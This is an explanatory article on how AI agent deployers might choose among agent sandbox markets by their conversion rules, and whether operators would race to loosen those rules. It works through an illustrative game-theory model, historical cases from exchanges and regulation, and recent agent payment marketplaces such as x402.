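# Venue shopping by AI agent deployers and competition between agent sandbox operators

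## Agent sandboxes and why a deployer would switch between them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as operating other software, buying services and dealing with other agents. An agent sandbox, or sandbox economy, is a bounded set of digital markets where agents trade with one another. The deployer is the person or firm that runs an agent there and receives what it earns. The sandbox operator runs the markets and sets their rules, including those on conversion, the exchange of credits or assets earned inside for money or goods outside. Open rules allow fast, large conversion, while tight rules cap, delay or screen it.

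Deployers who choose a sandbox because its rules suit them are venue shopping. If enough of them do this, operators may loosen their rules to keep them, including operators who would prefer to stay strict. Little research addresses this directly. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), which proposes testing agents in simulated markets, describes the application of standard theories of market dominance and entry to agent marketplaces as largely unexplored. Most of what economists and lawyers know about such competition comes from older settings, in which companies chose a state to incorporate in and shipowners chose a country to register their ships in.

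### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper from September 2025, sorts sandbox economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox may be built on purpose, for instance to experiment safely, or it may emerge as many firms adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox can affect the outside economy and the reverse. All four combinations are possible. Designers could build a sealed sandbox for tests, though the early proposals for AI sandboxes were for deliberate, permeable ones. A sandbox could also end up partly sealed by accident, if people and agents have practical difficulty paying each other. In an emergent and fully permeable sandbox, agents would simply take part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading toward something close to that by default.

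They worry that contagion could spread under that default. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and a crash like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading set off a sudden market collapse, could spread from a permeable sandbox to ordinary firms. But a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. They therefore consider a separate currency for agents as a controlled opening. Deployers could exchange it for ordinary money under regulation, perhaps with people overseeing the exchanges. They also discuss community currencies, which are local moneys issued by citizens' groups, companies or public bodies. One design principle for these is to forbid exchange altogether or, less strictly, to hold it to a low limit. A monthly cap on conversion is a limit of this kind.

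In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that very general AI capability might first appear in a group of cooperating agents rather than in one system. They want agent markets to run apart from real-world financial systems, with a person verifying an agent's financial transactions before they take effect outside. On this account, a tight conversion rule is a safety measure, and an operator who relaxes it to win customers weakens a protection that other people were relying on.

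In the September paper, Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a controllable design variable and, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, a collective property that is "not under the control of any single actor". Both claims can hold because each operator controls the conversion rule of its own sandbox, but nobody controls how agent trade divides among sandboxes. Suppose ten operators each host 10% of the trade. Nine let deployers convert 20% of their earnings, and the last lets them convert everything, so 28% of all agent earnings can leave. If deployers gradually move to the last operator until it hosts half the trade, the figure rises to 60% without any operator changing its rule.

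They conclude that changing the degree of permeability means solving a collective action problem, in which the parties would do better by acting together but each has reason to act alone. The parties could include governments, payment firms and users. Operators belong among them because they set the conversion rules, and if they depend on deployers for business, each has to consider what the others allow. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for agent economies with separated powers, leaves a version of this problem for future work, namely how a strict agent economy keeps compliance worthwhile while less-regulated agent populations compete with it from outside.

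### One deployer and two sandboxes

Suppose a deployer's agent checks invoices for other agents and earns 10,000 credits a month (all numbers here are invented). The sandbox operator exchanges credits for dollars one for one, but only up to 2,000 a month. A rival operator has the same kind of market and no cap. After a year in the first sandbox, the deployer holds 96,000 credits that it could not convert, and converting them would take four more years even if the agent stopped earning.

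Those credits still have some value, since they buy services inside the sandbox. If the deployer values a stuck credit at 80 cents, the discount *d* is 0.2. With monthly earnings *e* and a cap *c*, moving to the uncapped sandbox is then worth *d*(*e* − *c*) a month, or 1,600 dollars. The switching cost *S* is everything the deployer loses by moving, and the deployer recovers it after *S* / (*d*(*e* − *c*)) months. With a switching cost of 12,000 dollars, that is seven and a half months.

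A deployer who earns less than the cap gains nothing by leaving, so the deployers with the most to gain are the largest earners, whom the operator most needs to keep. The discount on credits is small where the sandbox offers plenty worth buying, and large where deployers fear that the operator will fail or devalue the credits. An operator can therefore keep deployers by making credits more useful inside the sandbox, without changing the cap.

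A deployer that switches mostly gives up its agent's reputation. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes agent marketplaces as relying on public profiles, reputation systems and repeated matching, and an agent that moves to a rival starts with no profile, reputation or past matches there. It also leaves behind unfinished contracts and familiar trading partners. It may lose the benefits of tight rules too, if buyers trust a market more when the operator screens outgoing money. If closing the account means forfeiting its balance, the potential loss grows by 6,400 dollars' worth of credits each month the deployer stays, four times the monthly gain from moving. The cap that gives the deployer a reason to leave therefore also makes leaving more expensive, though the deployer could reduce the loss by spending the credits first.

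A deployer could also keep one agent in the first sandbox, earning up to the cap, and run a copy in the other. The copy would have to build its own reputation unless the first agent's reputation carried over. Tomašev and colleagues propose identifiers that stay with an agent across platforms and signed credentials that attest to its record, such as completed transactions. They also recommend open standards so that agent markets do not turn into "walled gardens". These proposals are in tension with their interest in limiting permeability, because portable reputation makes it easier to switch sandboxes and so harder for any one operator to keep a cap that others lack.

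*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that platforms may instead block outside agents and push users towards the platforms' own agents, and suggests that legislation might target such blocking. That is a sensible complaint from the user's side, but blocking would also slow a race between operators.

### Operators can move as well

Deployers choose among operators, and operators, as companies, choose which country's law governs them. A deployer that switches operators gets different private terms, while an operator that relocates gets a different public supervisor and possibly different limits on which conversion rules are legal. If an operator in a strict country is losing deployers to a looser foreign rival, it might relocate and then loosen its own terms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a critique of risk-based AI regulation, treats shifting functions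 across organisational or jurisdictional boundaries as a rational response by firms whose obligations grow.

Such a move can be cheap for a business that exists mostly online. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) is about initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling new crypto tokens. In July 2017 the US securities regulator's DAO Report raised the prospect of enforcement against such sales. Buyers anywhere could reach a token sale, so issuers could in principle turn to Europe at little cost. This might explain a shift in sales, but the paper allows for other explanations.

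Moving the company does not always change the law that applies, however. The EU's AI Act covers systems on the EU market wherever the provider is based, as *Governance by Design* (2026) notes in contrasting it with Singapore's more experimental approach. An operator who relocates from Paris to Singapore and goes on serving French deployers has escaped less than it might hope. It may also answer for what those deployers do. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a firm that runs a general-purpose agent platform and does not guard against foreseeable misuse risks acquiring the obligations of a high-risk provider because of one deployer's high-risk use. That is a reason to screen deployers, which has nothing to do with competition for them. (The Act also provides for AI regulatory sandboxes. These are testing schemes under a public authority's supervision, a different thing from agent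 sandboxes.)

### Sorting or racing

Regulatory competition occurs when rule-setters adjust their rules to attract or keep those who can go elsewhere. The rule-setter may be a government or, as here, a private operator. In *Antitrust Regulation*, the economic historian Lamoreaux distinguishes regulatory arbitrage, in which businesses move in response to differences in the cost of regulation, from regulatory races, in which jurisdictions change their rules in response to the threat of such moves. People often confuse the two. Her interest began at a 2008 conference, where Congressman Barney Frank described how effectively businesses fought new rules by claiming they would have to leave. She asked whether he and his colleagues could assess those threats, and he replied that they needed scholars' help with that kind of question.

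*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) supports a favourable reading of this competition. People have no reason to state honestly how much they want of a public good such as policing, because someone who understates it can enjoy the good and avoid the tax. Tiebout answered that when towns provide the goods, moving house works like a purchase, because people's choice of town reveals what they want. A family that cares about schools picks a town that spends on schools, and another household picks one with a municipal golf course. In one of his examples, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, so taxes rise in towns with beaches. Residents who are indifferent to beaches weigh the tax they would save against the cost of moving, and if enough of them leave, the total amount of lifeguarding falls.

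The same reasoning favours variety among sandboxes. A research group that wants to watch agents misbehave harmlessly would choose a sandbox without conversion, a trading firm would choose an uncapped one, and nobody would need to impose a single rule on both.

Tiebout assumed that residents move freely, know how towns differ, have many to choose from and do not depend on a local job. He also assumed that each town has an optimal size and that towns below it look for newcomers. He took each town's taxes and services as fixed, so his model explains how people sort themselves among given rules but not how rule-setters change those rules to attract them. The assumption hardest to apply to sandboxes is that no town's services affect its neighbours. Tiebout relaxed it, observing that a town suffers if the next one has inadequate law enforcement, and he thought that large effects of this kind might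 call for some form of integration, as with state police. Permeability measures such effects. If a crash in an uncapped sandbox reaches ordinary firms, it harms people who chose a capped one, or no sandbox at all.

On the unfavourable reading, competition between sandbox operators could become a race to the bottom. In the usual sequence, described in Radaelli's *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, one country lowers its standards to attract capital or skilled workers, the others lose business and lower theirs, and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether sandbox operators face similar payoffs depends on what they gain from each deployer and what they lose through loose conversion.

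There is less evidence of a race to the bottom than the popularity of the phrase might suggest. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance. In a race, firms move in response to differences in regulation, and governments set policy to influence those moves. They found that these two conditions rarely occurred together. Far more often, political pressure within jurisdictions produced a varied pattern that resembled Tiebout's sorting. Where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation. Radaelli likewise finds that governments and markets respond less readily than models of races assume. He thinks the evidence better supports the political scientist David Vogel's "California effect", in which countries raise their standards to keep access to a strict market. *The Race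 to the Middle*, a law review article on American states, suggests that rules may also cluster around the mainstream, partly because companies want familiar regimes and because interoperable ones are worth more to everyone who uses them.

These findings concern governments, which answer to voters and have purposes besides attracting business. A private operator whose income depends on hosting deployers may have fewer reasons to hold out, so the low frequency of races among states is weaker comfort than it looks. Which reading fits sandboxes turns on conditions that the older cases can help to settle:

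- Do those under the rules really move, or do they only threaten to? A threat is enough to loosen a rule if the rule-setter believes it, and scholars still dispute how far the law of Delaware, the favourite legal home of large American companies, owes its shape to companies' freedom to leave.
- Do rule-setters change their rules in order to affect that movement, and can rivals copy the change before anyone has gained from it?
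- Who bears the cost of loose rules? If it falls on the deployers who chose them, Tiebout's sorting may serve everyone tolerably well. If it falls on outsiders, neither the deployer nor the operator has much reason to count it.
- Can those who might move compare the alternatives? Headline tax rates mean little when countries define taxable income differently, and Radaelli reports the paradox that tax competition should be fiercer after substantial harmonisation. A conversion cap is a single number and easy to compare. Delays, screening and the operator's exchange rate are not.
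- Can the place where the money arrives apply checks of its own? If banks and regulators outside a sandbox examine what comes out, an operator's generous rule is worth less to a deployer, and a move to a looser sandbox may gain it very little.

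## A worked game between competing sandbox operators

A small game with invented numbers can illustrate when sandbox operators would loosen their conversion rules to win deployers.

Several operators run sandboxes that differ only in their conversion rules. Together they collect 100 a month in fees, which they share equally as long as their rules match. Each operator chooses open or tight rules. If some are open and others tight, every tight operator loses a fraction *m* of its deployers and their fees to the open operators, which divide them equally. An open operator loses a fraction *k* of its revenue, because fast, large conversion attracts fraud, which leads to refunds and legal claims. Operators care only about the revenue they keep.

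Let *m*, the share of a tight operator's deployers who leave once an open rival exists, be 0.6. The rest stay, perhaps because they would lose their reputation by moving or because they earn less than the cap. Real deployers may be much less mobile, and a lower *m* weakens operators' incentive to adopt open rules.

### Two operators

Suppose *k* is 0.25. If both operators stay tight, each keeps 50. If one opens, it takes 30 of its rival's revenue, which raises its own to 80, and keeps three-quarters of that, or 60. The tight operator keeps 20. If both open, no deployer has a reason to move, and each operator keeps 37.5.

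| | Rival is tight | Rival is open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stays tight | 50 | 20 |
| Operator opens | 60 | 37.5 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each operator does better by opening, whichever rule its rival has, so both open. The deployers are then where they started, and each operator ends up with 12.5 less than if both had stayed tight.

At *k* = 0.4, an operator that opens against a tight rival keeps 60% of 80, or 48, which is less than the 50 it would get by staying tight. Against an open rival, it gets 30 by opening and 20 by staying tight. So neither operator gains by switching alone when both are tight or when both are open. Which of these two outcomes they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Above *k* = 0.6, an operator does better with tight rules whatever its rival does.

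The thresholds come from comparing payoffs. Against a tight rival, opening multiplies an operator's revenue by (1 + *m*)(1 − *k*), which exceeds 1 only if *k* is below *m*/(1 + *m*), or 0.375 here. Against an open rival, an operator keeps 1 − *k* of its revenue by opening and 1 − *m* by staying tight, so opening pays if *k* is below *m*. Opening is worth 30 in gross revenue in both cases, either won from a tight rival or kept from leaving for an open one. But the loss rate *k* applies to 80 if the rival is tight and to 50 if it is open, so opening first pays only at a lower *k* than following does.

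### Ten operators

When ten operators all stay tight, each keeps 10. The first to open takes 60% of its nine rivals' business, which is 54, and so serves 64. All ten stay tight only if 64(1 − *k*) is at most 10, so *k* must be at least 0.84. With *n* operators the threshold is *m*(*n* − 1)/(1 + *m*(*n* − 1)), which rises quickly with *n*. At *k* = 0.4, two operators who trust each other can both stay tight, but a third raises the threshold to 0.55 and makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

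The other threshold does not depend on the number of operators, because when everyone else is open, an operator that tightens loses *m* of its business and one that stays open loses *k*. Everyone staying open is therefore stable whenever *k* is below 0.6. When *k* is between 0.6 and 0.84, neither everyone staying open nor everyone tightening is stable. At *k* = 0.7 the payoffs are as follows.

| Number of open operators | Each open operator keeps | Each tight operator keeps |
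|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

A tight operator opens if it would keep more than 4.0 afterwards. The sixth to open keeps 4.2 and the seventh would keep only 3.8, so the market settles at six open and four tight operators. The tight operators hold only 16% of the business, and all ten together keep 41 of the original 100, although the market looks varied in the way Tiebout described. Even the open operators earn less than half of what they would if nobody had opened.

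The ten-operator threshold is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes one sandbox can grow to more than six times its size as soon as it opens. If the first sandbox to open could at most double its business, all-tight would need a *k* of only 0.5.

### Schelling's helmets and whales

The claim by Tomašev and colleagues that no single actor controls permeability rests on Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Schelling starts with an ice hockey player who told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. If the league required helmets, the player thought, everyone would wear them and "nobody would mind". Schelling studies choices between two options where each person's payoff depends on how many others pick the same one.

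With many players, he argues, it matters how large a group must be for its members to gain from restraint even if no one else joins. Sometimes a modest group is enough, as when some shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse and ignore the free riders. In other cases everyone must take part, as with the ten sandbox operators at *k* = 0.25. Each keeps 7.5 if all are open, but a tight operator keeps only 4 if even one rival is open. Nine operators who agreed on tight rules without the tenth would therefore each be worse off than if all ten had stayed open.

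The tenth operator would also be hard to persuade. Schelling observes that the more whalers restrict their catch, the more whales there are for a whaler who stays outside the scheme. Likewise, a sandbox operator gains more by staying out of a voluntary agreement as more of its rivals join. Opening raises its payoff from 4 to 7.5 when its nine rivals are open, and from 10 to 48 when they are tight.

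Schelling mainly concludes that the prisoner's dilemma is less special than its fame suggests, because many other payoff patterns also leave people with an outcome worse than one they could have reached together. He thinks it is more useful to distinguish good outcomes that hold once people reach them from those that need enforcement. Two sandbox operators at *k* = 0.4 need only confidence in each other, which a credible announcement might supply. At *k* = 0.25 an announcement would do little, because each operator would gain by breaking its word even if it believed the other's. The mix of six open and four tight operators resembles a third pattern in his paper, where the market settles at an inefficient mix of the two choices.

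Schelling also shows that the number of players can change the type of game. In his example, enlarging a group caught in a prisoner's dilemma can supply enough people for restraint to sustain itself. Adding sandbox operators has the opposite effect. Each newcomer increases what the first operator to open can take, and tight operators are safe only if every operator stays tight.

### Playing the game every month

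Operators choose their rules repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that opens. Suppose each operator keeps tight rules as long as all the others do, and all switch permanently to open rules once any one of them opens. The threat is credible at *k* = 0.25 because, once everyone is open, no operator gains by tightening alone.

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar of revenue due next period. With two operators, staying tight brings 50 every period, worth 50/(1 − δ) in total. A breach brings 60 once and 37.5 in every later period, worth 60 + 37.5δ/(1 − δ). Staying tight is at least as good if δ is at least (60 − 50)/(60 − 37.5), or 0.44. With ten operators, staying tight brings 10 every period, while a breach brings 48 once and 7.5 in every later period, so δ must be at least 38/40.5, or 0.94.

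A period here is the time rivals take to notice a breach and respond, so the requirement limits how long they can take. If an operator discounts future revenue at 10% a year, the threat deters it in a market of ten only if the others respond within about eight months, while in a market of two the other operator could take eight years. If the operator also expects a 30% chance of going out of business each year, as a young firm might, the eight-month limit falls to about seven weeks.

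Rivals can see a published conversion cap at once, but they may never learn that an operator has stopped checking withdrawals carefully. Schelling notes that discipline usually depends on whether people can observe individual choices or only the totals. If operators kept to their caps but quietly relaxed their screening, the market would still appear strict to outsiders.

Repeating the game does not guarantee restraint either. Operators who all expect open rules every month will choose them every month, and a mistaken accusation could end tight rules for good. *Regulating Competition in Age of Information under Network Externalities* (2019) models a similar problem among platforms whose updates can pre-empt one another's, so that each refreshes its information more often than would be best for all of them together. Because the loss is large, the paper uses a repeated game to design cooperation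 without payments between the platforms.

### Deployers and customers who prefer tight rules

The game assumes that deployers move only towards open rules. Futures exchanges, where traders buy and sell contracts for later delivery, offer some evidence on this. Traders there must post a margin, a deposit that covers part of the loss if they default. A high margin makes trading safer but more expensive.

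*Competition among Exchanges* (Santos and Scheinkman, 2001) describes a contest between Osaka and Singapore over contracts on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares. By the end of 1990 Osaka had more than 90% of the trade. Between January 1990 and August 1993 it raised its margins four times, while Singapore cut its own five times and raised them twice. Each increase sent business to the other exchange. In December 1993 Osaka's margin was 30% of a contract's face value and Singapore's was 15%, and Singapore had won back 30% of the trade. Barings, a British bank, was among the firms that moved. It later collapsed because one of its traders in Singapore had hidden large losses. The Singapore exchange had accepted, without checking, the bank's assurance that offsetting positions in Osaka covered its trades. The chairman of the French futures exchange blamed the battle for business, which he thought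 "increases the risk for everyone involved".

This looks much like the race in the game, but slower. On a rough reading, Osaka lost more than a fifth of its share in three years, while its margin was twice its rival's. If *m* were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the two-operator thresholds would fall to 0.17 and 0.2, and an operator losing a quarter of its revenue to fraud would stay tight.

But traders also value safety. In 1979 the Chicago Board of Trade limited the positions of the Hunt brothers, who were speculating heavily in silver, and they moved most of their trading to New York, where the rules were looser. Anyone selling silver futures in New York then had to worry that the Hunts would default. As the Hunts' finances worsened, the gap between New York and Chicago prices widened, which Santos and Scheinkman take as evidence that traders will pay to deal on an exchange with less risk of default.

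Huddart, Hughes and Brunnermeier (1999), in *Disclosure requirements and stock exchange listing choice in an international context*, built a model in which this second effect is stronger. Company insiders choose where to list their firm and profit by trading on information the public doesn't yet have. Ordinary investors lose money to the insiders, so they prefer the exchange that requires more disclosure. The insiders would prefer secrecy, but they need other people's orders to hide their own trades, so they follow the investors to the stricter exchange. Exchanges therefore compete by raising their standards. The result still holds with listing costs and limits on investors' freedom to trade abroad, although under such limits some firms list on the laxer exchange.

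Buyers in a sandbox correspond to the investors in that model, and deployers to the insiders. A buyer who wants an invoice checked has little direct interest in how quickly the seller can convert its credits, but does care whether a dishonest seller can take the payment and disappear before anyone complains. If buyers know the conversion rules and avoid sandboxes where this is easy, a deployer that moves to an open sandbox may find few customers there.

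The outcome changes if the 40% of deployers who previously stayed put prefer tight rules and will move to find them. With *k* still at 0.25 and one operator of each kind, the open operator serves 60 and keeps 45, while the tight one keeps 40. An operator now does better to stay tight whether its rival is tight (50 against 45) or open (40 against 37.5), so the dilemma disappears. With ten operators, the open ones share 45 and the tight ones share 40, and the market settles at five of each, with each open operator keeping 9 and each tight one keeping 8. Together they keep 85, compared with 41 in the earlier mixed market. Both kinds of operator now serve deployers who chose them, which is much closer to sorting.

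Other models and evidence also show that the direction can vary:

- Beladi, Oladi and Tay (2011), in *On Competition for Listings*, treat stock exchanges as sources of information about companies and find that they differentiate themselves, racing neither to the top nor to the bottom.
- *Does Stock Exchange Competition Lead to Less Disclosure?* predicts high disclosure standards where shares are hard to trade and a race to the bottom where trading is very easy. Disclosure makes trading easier on every exchange, which sharpens competition and cuts the fees an exchange can charge.
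- *Platform as a Rule Maker*, a study of cancellation rules on the rental site Airbnb, finds that rules favouring guests can bring both guests and hosts to the site or drive them away, depending on how strongly a rival site competes locally.

### Who pays for open rules, and who gains

The game counts only the losses that fall on the operator. Suppose each dollar of an open operator's revenue also costs outsiders 45 cents, for example because stolen money leaves through the sandbox. With two open operators, the operators lose 25 between them and outsiders lose 45. The payoffs in the table don't change, because no operator pays the 45. If a law made operators pay it, *k* would rise from 0.25 to 0.7, and two operators would both choose tight rules. Ten operators would settle at six open and four tight, as before. So in a crowded market, even full liability leaves most of the business under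 open rules, if deployers move as readily as the game assumes.

Liability may also change how deployers behave. In the model in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023), a platform free to choose takes on no liability for faulty goods, because doing so would make its sellers invest less in safety. Compulsory liability can help or harm consumers. It is more likely to help when the platform faces competition and less likely when sellers could not pay damages themselves, though it gives the platform a reason to screen out such sellers. Open conversion probably leads to more deployers who cannot pay damages, since a deployer that has already moved its earnings abroad may have nothing left.

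Santos and Scheinkman show why competition can produce adequate rules when losses stay inside the market. In their model, exchanges compete by setting margins and must cover the cost of defaults, so an exchange that requires too little collateral must offer traders worse terms. If exchanges can tell which traders are risky, competition leads them to require the right amount of collateral, while a monopolist would require less. If they cannot, margins may be too high or too low, depending on how severe the legal penalties for default are. A sandbox operator could likewise recover its fraud losses through higher fees, and deployers would then weigh those fees against the benefit of faster conversion. The game leaves this out by keeping *m* fixed while *k* varies.

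The published results are less comforting when losses spill over. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) models national bank regulators who care about both the stability and the profits of their banks. Because each country's rules affect other countries, regulators acting separately do worse than they could together. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) concludes that competing regulators set standards too low, but that under a common regulator countries lose the freedom to set rules that suit them. In its model, similar countries with closely linked financial systems are the most likely to adopt a common regulator. By analogy, operators of near-identical trading sandboxes could agree on a cap more easily than a trading firm and a university laboratory could.

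Open rules may also create value that the game leaves out, since faster conversion might attract deployers who would otherwise use no sandbox. If open rules brought in a third more business, two open operators at *k* = 0.25 would each keep 50, the same as under tight rules. With any larger increase, both would do better under open rules. Strict rules can shrink business sharply, as happened in futures trading. When the New York exchange COMEX more than tripled its copper margins in late 1965, at the government's request, daily trading fell from 832 contracts to 260.

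Deployers also gain from faster access to their money, but the operators' payoffs do not include that gain. An agreement on tight rules could therefore be good for operators and bad for everyone else. Schelling warns that the people who organise restraint may be conspirators setting up a monopoly, and competition law exists partly to stop such conspiracies.

The game assumes a fee proportional to business, but other kinds of fee would change operators' incentives. An operator paid per withdrawal would profit directly from conversion, while one that charged deployers a flat subscription would care mostly about keeping them. Teh (2022), in *Platform Governance*, finds that the type of fee can push a platform's rules towards too much or too little competition among sellers. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, find that stock exchanges compete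 hard on trading fees but earn good money from selling faster access, which gives them a reason to resist reforms that would make speed less valuable. An operator that sold priority withdrawals could have a similar reason to resist a cap.

### Rules between open and tight

Real operators can choose any cap, but small differences between caps may not move many deployers. The deployer of the invoice-checking agent would recover its switching cost in seven and a half months by moving to an uncapped sandbox. Moving from its cap of 2,000 to one of 3,000 would gain it only 200 dollars a month, so recovering the cost would take five years. An operator that wants to take established deployers from its rivals must therefore loosen its rules a lot at once and accept the resulting fraud. New deployers have no switching cost, so small differences could still matter in a fast-growing market.

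A large step may also draw a regulator's attention. *The Race to the Middle* argues that American states adopt mainstream rules partly to reduce the risk of federal intervention. An operator whose cap is close to everyone else's may likewise face less risk of intervention.

Intermediate rules could help operators tighten as well. Schelling adds a third option to his two and finds cases where a middle choice moves people from a bad outcome to a good one, although nobody ends up choosing it. If operators had all become open, the first to adopt a high cap would lose few deployers, because the cap would affect only the largest earners. Once several had adopted one, lowering the cap would be less risky for each of them.

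## Agent marketplaces in 2025 and 2026 and how easily agents can leave them

Much in the game depends on *m*, the share of deployers who leave a strict operator once a looser rival exists. Agents already sell services through several marketplaces and payment systems, which give some idea of how easily deployers can move. Most of these use ordinary money, stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to stay worth one dollar) or a token that trades on outside exchanges. Their operators therefore have less control over conversion than a sandbox operator with its own credits would, and they compete mainly on fees, screening and which agents they let in.

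### Payments through x402

x402 is a protocol for paying over the web. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that websites had hardly used. An agent requests something for sale, such as a market data feed, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay, usually in the stablecoin USDC. An intermediary, the facilitator, then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network's fee. The money goes from the buyer's wallet to the seller's.

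A seller who receives USDC holds something close to dollars and can withdraw it without a marketplace operator's approval. To move the money into a bank account, the seller usually has to sell the USDC on a crypto exchange. A seller who uses Stripe's *Machine payments* can skip that step, because the payments arrive in the seller's Stripe balance. Either way, the exchange or payment company has more control over conversion than the marketplace does. Stripe also accepts a second standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, which can take cards. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* described x402 as one of at least two standards competing to carry payments between machines, but a seller can accept both.

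The crypto exchange Coinbase started x402 and has since handed it to the x402 Foundation. The foundation began work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, according to its host, the Linux Foundation (2026). The x402 Foundation governs the protocol, but each facilitator sets its own fees and checks. Anyone can run a facilitator, and in its FAQ the x402 project anticipates private ones with their own identity checks.

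Coinbase charges sellers nothing for the first 1,000 transactions a month and a tenth of a cent for each one after that. A seller can also settle thousands of small payments in a single transaction. Coinbase declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. A smaller rival, xpay, does no such screening, requires no account key and pays the network fee itself. A seller can switch between the two by pointing its server at the other's web address. Sellers therefore have something close to a choice between tight and open rules, although the rules concern who may pay rather than how much a seller can convert.

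In its own comparison with Coinbase, however, xpay lists its lack of screening as a disadvantage and promotes its simple set-up. Circle, the company that issues USDC, advertises the screening on its Agent Marketplace. It continuously checks sellers' payout wallets against sanctions lists and removes sellers it has blocked, so buyers can choose among more than 600 services without doing those checks themselves. This is marketing, and a seller with something to hide might prefer a venue without screening, but the claims are consistent with some customers preferring stricter venues.

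A seller that leaves Coinbase's facilitator may also become harder to find. Coinbase runs a catalogue of paid services, the Bazaar, and adds a service after settling a payment for it. A seller that used only xpay would presumably need another way to get listed there.

### What agents earn there

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them. The payments totaled 44.1 million dollars, an average of about 32 cents each. Card networks cannot handle payments this small economically. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents for online card payments, which would take about 31 of the 32 cents.

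Most of this trade was not between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receiving wallets sent it. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. In another 64%, buyer and seller belonged to the same linked group of wallets. The largest group made 31.6 million payments to its own central wallet, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. This cost the group a net 6,917 dollars, a sum kept low partly because the facilitators paid the network fees. Ling and colleagues make no claim about what the operators intended, but point out that public rankings reward a high payment count.

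Only about 188,000 dollars could be traced from apparently independent buyers to services in the Bazaar. Total independent trade could be as high as 20.3 million dollars, because many of the recipients could not be identified. The Bazaar's 25,163 listings on Base directed payments to 811 wallets, of which 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was 3.96 dollars. Only 97 had earned 100 dollars or more. A monthly conversion cap of 2,000 dollars would affect almost none of these sellers, so it would give them no reason to move.

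The nearest thing to a test of whether x402 users move came on 1 January 2026, when the largest facilitator on Base began to charge for each payment. That facilitator, presumably Coinbase's, had relayed 64% of all payments over the whole period. Payments fell by about 680,000 that day, roughly half of December's daily average. At a fee of a tenth of a cent per payment, the group with 31.6 million payments would have owed about 31,600 dollars, more than four times its net cost.

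If its users had switched to free facilitators, the total should have held up, because Ling and colleagues counted payments through 30 facilitators. But the total averaged only about 145,500 payments a day over the following months. Most of the lost activity therefore seems to have stopped, although some could have moved to another blockchain or an unlisted facilitator. Some groups were also winding down at about that time, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes. The episode suggests that artificial trade is very sensitive to costs, but it is weak evidence of how genuine sellers would respond to a conversion cap.

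### Agentverse and Virtuals

Fetch.ai developed Agentverse, a marketplace and hosting service for agents, and now runs it as part of an alliance with other crypto projects. Agentverse's registry held more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026). Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025 over differences about the shared token and governance.

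Fetch.ai's *Agent Payment Protocol* lets a buying agent and a selling agent agree on an amount, a currency and a payment method. The default method is direct payment in Fetch.ai's own token, FET, but they can also use Stripe or the payment service Skyfire. A deployer paid through Stripe receives ordinary money, while one paid in FET has to sell the token to get it and risks the price falling before the sale.

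The operator can still influence how many users complete a purchase through its software. In Fetch.ai's *Stripe Horoscope Agent* example, an agent charges one dollar through Stripe before it writes a horoscope. The buyer needs an interface that can display Stripe's checkout, and Fetch.ai warns that its general chat assistant often does not display it. An agent that accepts only Stripe may therefore lose customers who use the assistant.

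Virtuals Protocol, a marketplace for agents that have their own tradable tokens, is closer to a sandbox with its own currency. Alea Research's *The Operating System for Autonomous Agents* (2025) reported that all activity there was settled in a token named VIRTUAL. Trades in agents' tokens carried a 1% fee, with 70% going to the agents' creators and the rest to the protocol's treasury. Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?* says that launching an agent costs 100 VIRTUAL and that users also pay agents for services in VIRTUAL. Token holders vote on how to use the treasury.

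Deployers can earn from services and from trading in their agents' tokens, and they turn VIRTUAL into money by selling it. Even without a cap, they discount a VIRTUAL balance because its price could fall, much as the deployer of the invoice-checking agent discounted stuck credits.

Virtuals also ties agents to its platform through their tokens. Once buyers have put 42,000 VIRTUAL into an agent's token, that money goes into a trading pool that is locked for ten years. The deployer can still offer the same service elsewhere, but the token's market stays on Virtuals, so moving the agent's best work away might reduce trading and the deployer's income from fees.

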